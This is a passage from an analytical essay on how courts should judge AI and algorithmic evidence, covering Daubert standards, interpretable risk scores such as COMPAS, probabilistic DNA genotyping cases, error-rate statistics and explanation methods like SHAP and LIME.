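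Those who favor exclusion argue partly that under *Daubert* judges should look at methods, and that a success rate is not a method. They list four factors (testability, error rate, peer review and general acceptance) and say that validation helps with only one. That seems too low, because a validation study shows that someone has tested the system and how often it was wrong, and other scientists can review the study.

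Supporters of exclusion argue more convincingly that a success rate describes how a system did on its test cases and may not hold for the case before the court. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 photographs of wolves and huskies and gets 980 right. If the 20 mistakes fall at random, 98% is a fair guide to any new photograph. But perhaps the test set contained exactly 20 huskies standing in snow, and the program called every one of them a wolf. The 98% would then badly mislead a court that had a photograph of a husky in snow. Anybody who knew that the program relied on snow to identify wolves would see this danger immediately.

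DeVito and Jurs illustrate this with Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in the 1890s for apparently doing arithmetic. He tapped out his answers and was right about 90% of the time. Controlled experiments later showed that he was watching the questioner's body language to tell when to stop tapping. DeVito and Jurs conclude that nobody could know when Hans would be right without knowing what he was doing.

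Investigators discovered by testing that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to cues from his questioners. They could not look inside his head, just as a lawyer cannot read a network's weights. They varied the conditions, such as whether the questioner knew the answer, and observed when he tapped the wrong number. The story supports better testing at least as much as it supports exclusion.

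Their other example, from computer science, is partly wrong. They describe a neural network that was very reliable at telling wolves from huskies until its makers realised that all the huskies in their data stood in snow. In the original experiment, reported by Ribeiro and colleagues in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the snow was behind the wolves. More importantly, the researchers made the classifier bad on purpose. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that snow distinguished the wolves from the huskies, and trained a simple statistical classifier on features from an existing neural network. It answered "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light patch at the bottom of the picture.

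The experiment tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After the students saw explanations marking the parts of each picture that most influenced the prediction, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

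The experiment shows that people judge a system very differently once they know what it relies on. It does not show how often well-tested systems have hidden flaws, because the researchers planted this one. It is also an awkward example for anyone who wants to exclude opaque systems, because the students learned about the snow from a post-hoc explanation.

The same paper contains an unstaged example that better supports DeVito and Jurs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using a collection of online posts that many researchers had used. It was right 94% of the time on other posts from the collection, but only 57% of the time on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would have given 50%. It had learned to rely on clues such as message headers and authors' names, which didn't help with web pages. A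 version trained without many of these clues did better on the web pages (69%) but worse on the posts (89%), so anyone choosing between the two programs by their scores on the posts would have picked the wrong one.

A court could face the same problem if the police used a voice-comparison program on a call from a prison telephone, but its makers had tested it only on studio recordings. A supporter of validation would say that the makers should have tested it on prison calls, which is a good answer if somebody realises that the type of recording matters. But testers can vary only the conditions they think of, and knowing how a system works can suggest conditions they would otherwise miss.

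### Where the tiers are hard to apply

The comparison with a human expert also weighs against exclusion. Rule 702 lets a witness qualify as an expert through experience. In *Kumho Tire*, the 1999 decision that extended *Daubert* to technical experts, the Supreme Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. It suggested asking whether others in the field would accept the tester's preparation, and nobody expects an explanation of how the tester's nose distinguishes the odours.

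DeVito and Jurs could reply that an experienced witness still has to connect her experience to her opinion, as the official note to Rule 702 requires. But whatever she says about her own judgement is a post-hoc explanation, and the court cannot check whether it describes how she reached her opinion. Giving reasons makes an expert easier to question, but the reasons can be worthless. Experts on hair and bite marks, which DeVito and Jurs cite as warnings of what happens when courts are too trusting, easily gave juries reasons but lacked good evidence that their methods worked. The US president's science advisers exposed this problem in hair comparison by examining the studies behind it.

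Excluding all opaque systems would also keep out some results that people can easily check. Suppose a speech-recognition network transcribes a secret recording. Nobody can explain how it turned the sounds into words, but the jurors can listen to the recording and compare it with the transcript. They have no similar way to check a network's estimate that two blurred faces belong to the same man.

Excluding these systems can also hurt defendants, a point DeVito and Jurs do not discuss at length. Rule 702 applies to both sides' experts. If a court excludes neural face comparison as too opaque, a defendant cannot use it to show that the man in the video is somebody else.

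Tier two raises a different difficulty because it treats secrecy as the only obstacle to understanding. DeVito and Jurs describe DNA-mixture programs as expert systems, a name usually given to programs built from a specialist's rules, but these programs are mainly statistical. They compute the same kind of ratio as in the burglary example's shoe print, but must weigh a huge number of ways in which several people's DNA could have combined. An expert with the code could check the formulas and look for programming errors, which is valuable, and most courts have admitted the results without allowing such checks. Publishing the code would satisfy DeVito and Jurs's demand for transparency, but the calculation would still be too long for her to follow one defendant's result by hand from beginning to end.

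Even explicit rules can be too numerous to follow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is entirely symbolic, but no one will ever read all 17 million lines. A trace usually reduces this problem because a party has to read only the rules used in her own case. But if a program applied 10,000 rules to every case and added up their effects, its trace would be about as informative as a printout of a neural network's weights. The program would have to go into tier one because every rule is open and readable, even though nobody could explain its result to a jury.

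### A right to a glass box

Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin, a computer scientist, avoid this last problem by asking whether people can actually understand the model in use. If people can, Garrett and Rudin call the model interpretable, or a glass box. A program of 10,000 overlapping rules fails this test.

Models learned from data can pass it. Garrett and Rudin distinguish the learning algorithm, which searches past cases for patterns, from the model it produces. The algorithm can be as complicated as its designers like if the model is simple. Their example comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper of which Rudin is a co-author. It predicts whether somebody will be charged with a new crime within two years:

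1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A man of 21 with one prior offence is too old for rule 1 and has too few offences for rules 2 and 3, so the prediction is no. If a clerk enters somebody else's offence on his record, he appears to have two, rule 2 applies, and the prediction changes to yes. His lawyer can see which entry caused the change and ask for proof of it. Once trained, the system is symbolic and has a faithful trace, even though no person wrote its rules.

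To find such a list, the learning algorithm gives every candidate a cost:

cost = share of people predicted wrongly + 0.005 × number of rules

The final "otherwise" does not count as a rule here. Each run used the records of 6,217 people, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it prevents at least 32 wrong predictions, which keeps the lists short.

There are too many possible lists to test them all, but the algorithm can reject most of them without testing them. Each person gets the prediction of the first rule that fits, so later rules can never correct a mistake made by an earlier one. If the first two rules of a list already score worse than the best complete list found so far, the algorithm can reject every list that begins with those two rules. Once it has tested or rejected every list, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on those records.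 Angelino and colleagues report that it usually finds the best list in seconds and finishes the proof within about ten minutes.

Despite the proof, the list can still be wrong about people outside those records. The researchers ran the search ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and did not always get the same list. A man of 24 with two prior offences gets a no under the version that represents seven of the runs and a yes under the version that represents the other three. Every version is readable, but which answer he gets depends on whose records were in the sample.

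Other glass-box models use points. Garrett and Rudin reproduce a score that courts in New Mexico used to estimate the risk that an arrested person would commit a new crime:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
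| Failures to appear in court in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence of incarceration | 2 |

The man of 21 has one misdemeanour conviction. Suppose he also had another charge pending and missed one court date last year. He scores 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 out of a possible 13. If his lawyer can show that prosecutors had dropped the other charge before the alleged offence, he scores 4. A judge can do this calculation on paper. As Garrett and Rudin point out, she may also be surprised that the seriousness of the current charge does not count.

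The table contains no reason why a pending charge, which nobody has proved, should count three times as much as a felony conviction. The two may have different statistical links with later arrests, but judges usually give a different kind of reason. The man in New Mexico can check the facts and the addition, but he has no statute to compare the weights with, whereas someone who disagrees with the British Nationality Act program can compare its rules with the Act. Angelino and colleagues warn that their rule lists predict but do not identify causes, so nobody should base policy on them.

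Garrett and Rudin's proposal is less absolute than DeVito and Jurs's but applies more widely. Courts would presume that the government must use glass-box AI in criminal cases, though the government could overcome this presumption with strong evidence. The presumption would cover police investigations as well as trials. In *People v. Reyes*, New York police had a security video of someone stealing packages from a mailroom. A facial-recognition search produced one possible match, and a detective compared that photograph with the video and decided that they showed the same person. The search led police to the defendant, but prosecutors never offered it as evidence, so a rule excluding opaque evidence would have made no difference.

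### Whether readable models make more mistakes

If glass-box models were less accurate, a right to them would mean more innocent people in jail, more dangerous people released, or both. Garrett and Rudin call this trade-off between accuracy and transparency a myth, though they say many judges and scholars assume it exists. Most of their evidence concerns predictions of reoffending, especially a commercial program called COMPAS. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

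In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that basing his sentence on a COMPAS score violated his right to due process because the company kept the score's workings secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument. According to Garrett and Rudin, it emphasised that COMPAS was proprietary and that judges remained free to decide how to use the score. It did require written warnings for sentencing judges, including one that COMPAS relies on data about groups. Garrett and Rudin object that a warning does not help a defendant whose score is wrong because of a typing error.

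COMPAS's accuracy does little to justify its secrecy. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared it with 400 people recruited online who had little or no experience of criminal justice. Each person read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that the recruits were right 62% of the time on average and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS.

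Angelino and colleagues started with records of 7,214 people who had received COMPAS scores before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 6,907 with no missing data. Their rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, and as accurate as methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to read.

In those records, 46% of people faced a new charge within two years. A program that always predicted "no" would have been right 54% of the time, so 65% is not a high standard to match. Garrett and Rudin also report that Broward County apparently spent years judging pretrial risk with a COMPAS score meant for parole decisions. Secrecy can hide such an error, but the error also means that COMPAS might do better when used as intended. The comparison with random forests avoids that problem and supports Garrett and Rudin more directly.

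The company behind COMPAS, equivant, disputes part of the criticism. Dressel and Farid wrote that the program uses 137 features. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* calls this highly misleading, because most of the 137 items concern defendants' needs and play no part in predicting risk. It also says the study lacked an independent validation sample. If equivant is right about the items, the risk model may be fairly small and might be easy to understand if the company published it.

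That would make COMPAS a poor example of a program too complicated to read. Similarly, Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that New York City refused to disclose the code of a DNA program it had developed, even though the code was not inherently unreadable. In such cases, a court may only need to order disclosure and would not have to require a new kind of model.

Garrett and Rudin still have the stronger argument for data that fits in a table, such as ages and numbers of convictions. They argue that whether somebody is charged again depends partly on luck, such as whether they happen to meet a police patrol. When luck matters that much, many different models will predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. A government that wants to use an unreadable risk score should therefore have to show that it tried a readable one.

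### Faces, voices and text

The same explanation suggests that the claim will fail for tasks like identifying a face in a clear photograph, where luck has little effect on the answer. The answer is in the picture, and the difficulty is extracting it from millions of pixels. Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are the best method for images, sound and large bodies of text, but they argue that designers can build networks that show some of their reasoning.

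Garrett and Rudin give the example of a system for identifying birds, which computer scientists presented in 2019. It compares regions of a new photograph with regions of training photographs and shows the user which ones it matched. For a red-bellied woodpecker, it might point to the bright red cap. Garrett and Rudin report that it was as accurate as comparable networks that could not show such matches.

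A face-matching system of this kind could show that it had relied mainly on the defendant's left ear. His lawyer could then point out that a shadow falls across the ear in the security video, or call an expert on ears. This information would help her far more than a score alone. But the network still uses learned weights to decide how similar two ears are, and nobody can say what made it rate these two as a close match. The system therefore does not meet Garrett and Rudin's own definition, under which a person can trace the decision step by step, and they say that such networks have only "a specialized notion of interpretability". Success with birds is also weak evidence that the method would work on faces, because choosing among a fixed list of species is easier than finding one man among millions of strangers, some of whom look very like him.

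Garrett and Rudin give no similar example for voices or text. Ribeiro and colleagues considered very small models unsuitable for text because a formula with five to ten features can include very few words. Nobody has built a model that a person can follow and that analyses documents as well as the best language models. For some tasks, however, a language model can write a readable program that is more accurate than the model itself, as GPT-6 did for tax returns. GPT-6 worked from the tax authority's written instructions, but no such instructions exist for recognising a face.

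For face recognition, courts and police may have to choose between an opaque system and none. Garrett and Rudin would choose none, at least until a glass-box version exists, and they approve of the several dozen American localities that have stopped using it. One of their main worries is racial bias, but the strongest evidence they cite for it came from measuring results. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST ran 189 face-recognition algorithms on photographs of people whose identities it knew, and found that they misidentified Black faces more often than white ones, in some cases up to a hundred times as often.

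## The case for judging a system by its measured accuracy

NIST measured racial bias in face recognition by counting the algorithms' mistakes, without working out how any of them recognised a face. Many forensic scientists and several appeal courts think judges should assess machine evidence the same way. In their view, a court can rely on a system that has rarely been wrong in tests under conditions like those of the case, whether it works by rules, equations or learned weights.

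Supporters of this view point out that courts already rely on human experts whose judgement nobody can inspect, such as perfume testers and fingerprint examiners. In 2016 the US president's science advisers concluded that the only way to show whether an examiner can apply a method is to measure "how often the examiner gets the correct answer". *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, NIST's review of the field, quotes this passage (Butler, Iyer et al., 2024). If testing can justify relying on an expert whose judgement nobody can inspect, it is hard to see why it could never justify relying on a program.

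Testing sometimes favours the program. An examiner who compares DNA profiles by eye may know about the other evidence against the suspect. Sutton (2021), in *United States v. Gissantaner*, cites studies suggesting that this knowledge affects her interpretation, often to the suspect's disadvantage. A program that receives only the DNA data cannot be biased in this way.

### From a mixed DNA sample to a likelihood ratio

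The main court disputes over measured accuracy have concerned probabilistic genotyping, in which programs analyze the results of DNA tests. At certain places in human DNA, called loci, a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Each version is an allele, labeled by its number of repeats. A person normally has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA at about 20 loci and produces a chart with a peak for each allele. The position of a peak identifies the allele, and its height shows roughly how much of that allele the sample contained.

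Three or more peaks at one locus usually mean that the sample is a mixture. The chart does not show which peaks came from the same person. When there is very little DNA, an allele may fail to copy and leave no peak. Stray DNA can add a peak, and the copying process creates small false ones.

An analyst tells the program how many people contributed and gives it two hypotheses to compare. Usually *H*₁ is that the suspect and some unknown people left the DNA, and *H*₂ is that only unknown people did, none of them related to him. If *E* is the chart, the program calculates the likelihood ratio:

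LR = *P*(*E*|*H*₁) / *P*(*E*|*H*₂)

The burglary example used this kind of ratio for a shoe print. For DNA, the hard part is calculating the two probabilities.

Take one locus and a stain on a victim's shirt. Both sides accept that the stain contains her DNA and one other person's. She has alleles 10 and 12, and the chart has peaks at 10, 12 and 14. If no peak is missing or false, the other person must have a 14. The peak at 10 is also much taller than the one at 12, which suggests that the other person has a 10 as well. Suppose that 20% of the alleles in the population are 10s, 30% are 12s and 10% are 14s. Only three pairs are possible (the third column is invented for the example):

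| Other person's alleles | Share of people with this pair | Probability of the chart if the other person has this pair | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 14 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.032 |
| 12 and 14 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 14 and 14 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The suspect has alleles 10 and 14, so *P*(*E*|*H*₁) is 0.8. Under *H*₂ the other person could be anybody, so the program adds up the last column and gets 0.04. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.04 = 20. A suspect with 12 and 14 would have a ratio of only 2.5. The program then combines the results from all the loci, roughly by multiplying them, so six loci with a ratio of 20 each would give about 64 million.

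The ratio depends heavily on which hypotheses are compared. Butler and his co-authors reproduce an example in which the same chart gave a ratio of over 4,000 under one pair of hypotheses but only 8 under another, where the alternative to the suspect was his brother.

With three or four contributors and possible missing alleles, there are far too many combinations to list in a table. The third column also depends on how much DNA each person left, which nobody knows. The two programs most used in the United States, STRmix and TrueAllele, therefore use repeated random sampling, a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. In its simplest form it works like this:

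1. The program guesses everyone's alleles and how much DNA each person left, and calculates the peaks that such a mixture should produce.
2. It changes part of the guess at random and calculates the peaks again.
3. If the new guess fits the real chart better, the program keeps it. If the new guess fits only half as well, the program keeps it with a probability of one half, and so on.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many thousands of times and records how often each pair of alleles comes up.

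In the shirt example, the other person would have 10 and 14 in about 73% of the guesses, 14 and 14 in 18%, and 12 and 14 in 9%. These shares are proportional to the values in the third column, so using them instead gives the same ratio of 20.

Since the sampling is random, two runs rarely produce exactly the same number. Butler and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which three laboratories ran one program on the same 265 mixtures. More than 92% of the ratios agreed within a factor of ten.

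Scientists wrote the equations in such a program, and its main quantities stand for physical things, such as the amount of DNA somebody left, so it is not a neural network. It is not a rule system either, because no single chain of steps leads to the result. People have used looser labels in court. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, has called it an expert system, while defence lawyers have called it artificial intelligence.

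### What courts have accepted as proof

In 2015 police found a pistol in a locked chest in Daniel Gissantaner's house in Michigan. As a convicted felon he could not legally have a gun, but the chest belonged to another man who lived there and had the only key. The pistol had DNA from three people on it. According to STRmix, one of them had left 7% of the DNA (eight or nine cells), and the likelihood ratio for Gissantaner being a contributor was 49 million.

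The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan excluded this result in *United States of America v. Daniel Gissantaner* (2019). The court mainly doubted whether the police laboratory had tested STRmix on mixtures in which one person had left so little DNA. The laboratory's summary of its tests did not mention such mixtures. It later supplied data showing that it had tested some, but left out the likelihood ratios and the rate of false matches. When the government appealed, a group of evidence scholars filed a brief on testing and peer review. Duke Law (2020) notes that the trial court had focused on this gap in the laboratory's own validation.

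The appeal court reversed the decision in 2021. Sutton's opinion relies on more than 50 peer-reviewed articles about STRmix and on its use in over 45 laboratories. In one study, scientists compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people who had not contributed to them, and STRmix wrongly linked about 1% of these people to the mixtures, mostly with low ratios. The police laboratory and the FBI had also tested some mixtures with even smaller contributions than Gissantaner's. The court thought the defence could raise the missing error rates in cross-examination.

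Sutton also finds it puzzling that anyone would trust STRmix's estimate of 7% and then doubt its other results because 7% is so little. But a kitchen scale can correctly show that it holds only about two grams of saffron and still be useless for telling two grams from three. The trial judge had asked how often STRmix is wrong about samples like this one, which is the most important question if courts are to judge systems by measured accuracy. The appeal court had better evidence that the program could handle such samples than of how often it failed on them.

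*People v. Wakefield* was a murder case in New York, which still uses the *Frye* test of general acceptance. The state laboratory could use only four of the 15 loci in a stain on the back of the victim's collar. It calculated that one unrelated person in 1,088 could have contributed to the stain. TrueAllele also used low peaks in the DNA data that the laboratory had ignored, and gave a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion. The two figures measure different things, but jurors would be unlikely to treat them as equally strong.

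DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, accepted about 25 validation studies and approval by the state's forensic science commission as evidence that TrueAllele worked. Perlin, its developer, had taken part in most of the studies. DiFiore called that a legitimate concern but noted that laboratories had carried out four studies independently, including one in which the state police laboratory tested mixtures of DNA from up to four people. Judge Rivera thought the trial court had been wrong to admit the result based on studies by interested parties, though she upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. Developers can count errors accurately and still choose which mixtures to test and which results to publish.

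Wakefield's own expert agreed at trial that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord, but suggested that it might have got there indirectly, for example through something both men had touched. The software cannot determine how the DNA got there, however accurate it is.

In *United States v. Anderson*, police found a gun in a bag with the defendant's identity card. The state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on it. TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. In 2023 Judge Brann ruled the evidence admissible, citing peer review, studies of false matches, compliance with forensic standards and general acceptance. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal the ruling.

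Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, upheld it in March 2026. By then courts had much more to go on than in *Wakefield*:

- The government listed 42 validation studies. Eight had passed peer review, and its expert, the founder of the company behind TrueAllele, had co-written seven of those.
- A 2014 study that he ran with Virginia's forensic laboratory found false matches in 0.005% of comparisons. He put the error rate of human analysts at 2% to 6%.
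- Five other programs gave similar ratios for the gun.

The court did not require the company to reveal its source code, because the defence could run the program itself. A New Jersey court, however, had ordered disclosure in *State v. Pickett*. The agreement among six programs makes a fault found only in TrueAllele much less likely, but it does not rule out a mistake in the state laboratory's chart, which all six would have started from.

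### What outsiders cannot check

Appeal courts have been more satisfied with this evidence than NIST's scientists are. In the final version of their review, from December 2024, Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best tool available for DNA mixtures, but say the public validation data are too limited for an outsider to judge how reliable it is. Many of the 72 published studies and 20 laboratory reports they summarise omit the likelihood ratio for each sample or the number of alleles the contributors shared. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their data in private, but Butler and colleagues declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

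Bove answers that outside review of this kind has never been decisive under *Daubert*, and that peer review and general acceptance are enough. This may be a correct reading of the precedents. But a defendant needs to know how the program performed on mixtures like the one in his case, and he cannot learn that from a peer-reviewed article that reports only overall results.

Public results show how much this can matter. In one proficiency test with a four-person mixture, participants reported ratios from 100 to 10²⁸, and seven wrongly excluded a contributor. In another study, STRmix calculated that one mixture's chart was about 10 million times more probable if a particular person had contributed, while TrueAllele calculated that it was about 100 million times more probable if that person had not. Both programs had been through many validation studies. These are extreme cases. A comparison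 of eight laboratories found almost identical results once a person had left roughly 100 to 150 picograms of DNA, which is more than the 49 picograms attributed to Gissantaner.

Butler and colleagues add that no likelihood ratio is the true one, because each depends on assumptions. Scientists can still test whether a program exaggerates. If it does not, every chart to which it gives a ratio of 100 or more is at least 100 times as probable when the suspect contributed as when he did not. The total probability of these charts cannot be more than 1 when he contributed, so it cannot be more than 1 in 100 when he did not. A program that gives ratios of 100 or more to 2% of people who contributed nothing therefore overstates the evidence.

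This works well for a ratio of 100, but nobody can check a ratio of 11.5 trillion this way. STRmix's co-developer John Buckleton and colleagues, quoted in the review, say that testing a ratio of a billion takes more than a billion comparisons or a special sampling method. The government's expert in *Anderson* nevertheless estimated the chance of a false match at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody could have counted errors that rare, so the figure must have come from a calculation that assumes the model is right. The government therefore can't use it to rebut a defendant who disputes the model.

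Experts also disagree about what makes a program "validated". *When Disciplines Disagree* (Schwartz, 2024) describes how courts side with forensic scientists, who validate a program mainly by testing it on known samples. Software engineers also want a written specification, a search for possible points of failure and an independent inspection of the code. In a Minnesota case, a computer science professor found that STRmix lacked all three, but the judge held that it did not have to meet software standards.

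### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a program makes no mistakes in 300 tests. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because a program that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, if the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

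(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence. A program with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making so few errors.

| Tests, all without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

If only 20 of the 300 tests involved mixtures as difficult as the one in the case, the upper bound on the error rate for such mixtures is 14%. A lawyer who tells the jury that the error rate is below 1% is then using the bound for all 300 tests. The *Gissantaner* opinion describes only four mixtures from the Michigan laboratory with a comparably small contribution, and one of them came from an old criminal case, where nobody knows for certain whose DNA was present. Four successes alone would be consistent with an error rate as high as 53%, so the court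 needed the results from the FBI and other laboratories.

The number of comparisons can make a study look bigger than it is. The three-laboratory study of 265 mixtures included 56,857 comparisons with people who had not contributed to the mixture. If something about one mixture causes the program to make an error, it may make errors in many of the comparisons with that mixture. For errors of that kind, the number of independent tests is closer to 265.

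The formula also partly supports the software engineers. A coding fault that affects one mixture in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance of showing up in 300 tests. Someone reading the code might find it immediately, although they might not be able to say how often it matters.

DeVito and Jurs object that a good record in tests may not carry over to the case before the court. They are right if only 20 tests resemble the case, because even with no mistakes in those tests, the upper bound on the error rate is 14%. Another 280 tests of the same kind, also without a mistake, would lower the bound to 1%, and nobody would have to explain how the program works. The true rate is probably already much lower than 14% if the program did well on harder mixtures, with more people or less DNA.

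Deciding which tests resemble the case is harder. For DNA mixtures, scientists know much of what makes a sample difficult: the number of contributors, the amount of DNA, each person's share, how far the DNA has decayed and how many alleles the contributors have in common. Even four levels of each factor give 1,024 combinations, and testing every combination 300 times would take 307,200 mixtures. No laboratory will test that many, so laboratories test some combinations and assume that the ones in between behave similarly. This assumption is reasonable for DNA because scientists understand why having less DNA makes the result less certain.

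People may not understand how a neural network works, so testers may never think to vary the condition that matters, such as the snow behind the wolves or the body language that Clever Hans was watching. Judging a system by its results alone is therefore easiest when people already know a good deal about how it works.

### Applying the same test to faces and voices

Measured accuracy can still make an unexplained network useful in court. Suppose police have a recording of a threatening call from a prison telephone, and a neural network gives the caller's voice and the defendant's a similarity score of 0.93. That score cannot be interpreted by itself, so the laboratory runs the network on pairs of recordings from the same telephone system. It gives scores above 0.9 to 800 of 1,000 pairs from the same speaker and to 4 of 1,000 pairs from different speakers. A score above 0.9 is therefore 0.8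 / 0.004 = 200 times as probable if the defendant made the call as it is if another speaker like those tested did.

The jury could use this result without knowing how the network compares voices. The figure of 200 is imprecise, because it depends on only four errors. By the usual statistical methods, the true rate of such errors could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 80 to 730. The ratio would probably also be too high if the other speakers in the test had different accents from the defendant's, because the network would have had an easier task than in the real case.

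For faces, the error rate depends on how police use the network. Suppose it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. That rate is impressive if police already have a suspect and compare his photograph with a single image from a security camera. If they search ten million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches, even if the culprit's photograph is not in the collection. The FBI's figure of 86% does not measure the risk of a false match, because a list of fifty candidates contains at least 49 wrong ones.

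An overall rate can also hide differences between groups, such as the one NIST found between Black and white faces. If a network's false-match rate is one in 100,000 for white men and one in 1,000 for Black men, a court that heard only the average for everyone in the test could greatly underestimate the risk that a Black defendant is the wrong man.

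## The case for neural systems that explain their outputs

A defendant can dispute a neural network's error rate, but even a rate from tests on people very like him doesn't show what in the photograph or recording led the network to identify him. Some computer scientists and lawyers believe that a court can have both the network's accuracy and reasons to examine if each output comes with an explanation. Courts already accept something similar from human experts, who explain their judgements after making them.

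Supporters can add that symbolic systems often fail to provide the explanations expected of them. *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an article for France's data protection authority, cites a report on French public bodies that could not explain the results of their own rule-based benefit software. The code was decades old, and programmers had added each change in the law on top of the last. A neural network that gave every claimant a usable explanation would serve claimants better than such software.

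However, lawyers and engineers mean different things by "explanation". Richmond, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explainable AI and Law* that a legal explanation justifies a decision, while a technical one describes what caused it. A faithful technical explanation could therefore show that the decision had an unlawful cause, such as the claimant's race, so she would want to see it and the other side might prefer to give her a different one.

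### Explaining a score by changing the inputs

Suppose a welfare office uses a neural network to give each claim a fraud score between 0 and 1, and investigates every claim that scores above 0.5. A woman who has just moved house and gets her wages in cash scores 0.90. When the office reruns the network on altered versions of her claim, the score is 0.20 with neither fact, 0.30 with only the move, and 0.40 with only the cash wages.

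It is surprisingly hard to say how much the move contributed. It adds 0.10 to the score of somebody without cash wages and 0.50 to the score of somebody with them. SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, settles this by averaging. It starts from a reference claimant, here one with neither fact, adds the facts in every possible order, and averages what each fact adds:

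| Order | Added by the move | Added by the cash wages |
|---|---|---|
| Move first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Cash wages first | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The two averages add up to 0.70, which is exactly the difference between her score and the reference claimant's. The general formula comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For fact *i* out of *n* facts, the contribution is

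φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a set of the other facts, |*S*| is the number of facts in it, and *f*(*S*) is the score when the network has only those facts about the claimant and takes the rest from the reference claimant. The sum covers every possible *S*. With two facts, *S* is either empty or contains the other fact, and the first bracket is ½ in both cases, which gives the averages in the table. With 20 facts there are over a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample. They also usually average over many reference claimants instead of using one.

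LIME is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used to show students that a classifier relied on snow to recognise wolves. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the system on each, and fits a simple formula *g* to the scores. It chooses the *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]² + Ω(*g*)

The network gives the altered copy *z* a score of *f*(*z*). The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies that closely resemble the original, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complicated formulas.

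For the fraud score, *g* would be a constant, plus one amount for the move and another for the cash wages. Suppose the version with neither fact differs so much from the real claim that LIME gives it almost no weight. The formula that fits the other three scores then adds 0.50 for the move and 0.60 for the cash wages. SHAP gave 0.30 and 0.40 for the same claim and the same network. Both results are correct, because LIME, with these weights, measures how far the score would fall if one fact were different, while SHAP divides up the difference in score between this claimant and the reference claimant. A judge who sees only a chart labelled "importance" could easily confuse the two measures.

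A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, without using these numbers. If the claimant had not moved, her score would have been 0.40 and the office would not have investigated her. A second correct counterfactual is that her score would have been 0.30 without the cash wages. Anyone who can run the network can check both.

There are usually far too many counterfactuals for each decision. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a standard set of loan data with 20 facts about each applicant and found more than 100 counterfactuals for every person. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan and leave out that a different age would have too.

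### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of data.

One comparison of explanation methods used a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant to reproduce COMPAS's labels of high and low risk. Pairs of methods agreed fairly well on which five facts mattered most, but any two lists of five facts out of seven must share at least three. They agreed less when the order or the direction of the effects also had to match. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods ranked the seven facts in broadly opposite orders for some defendants.

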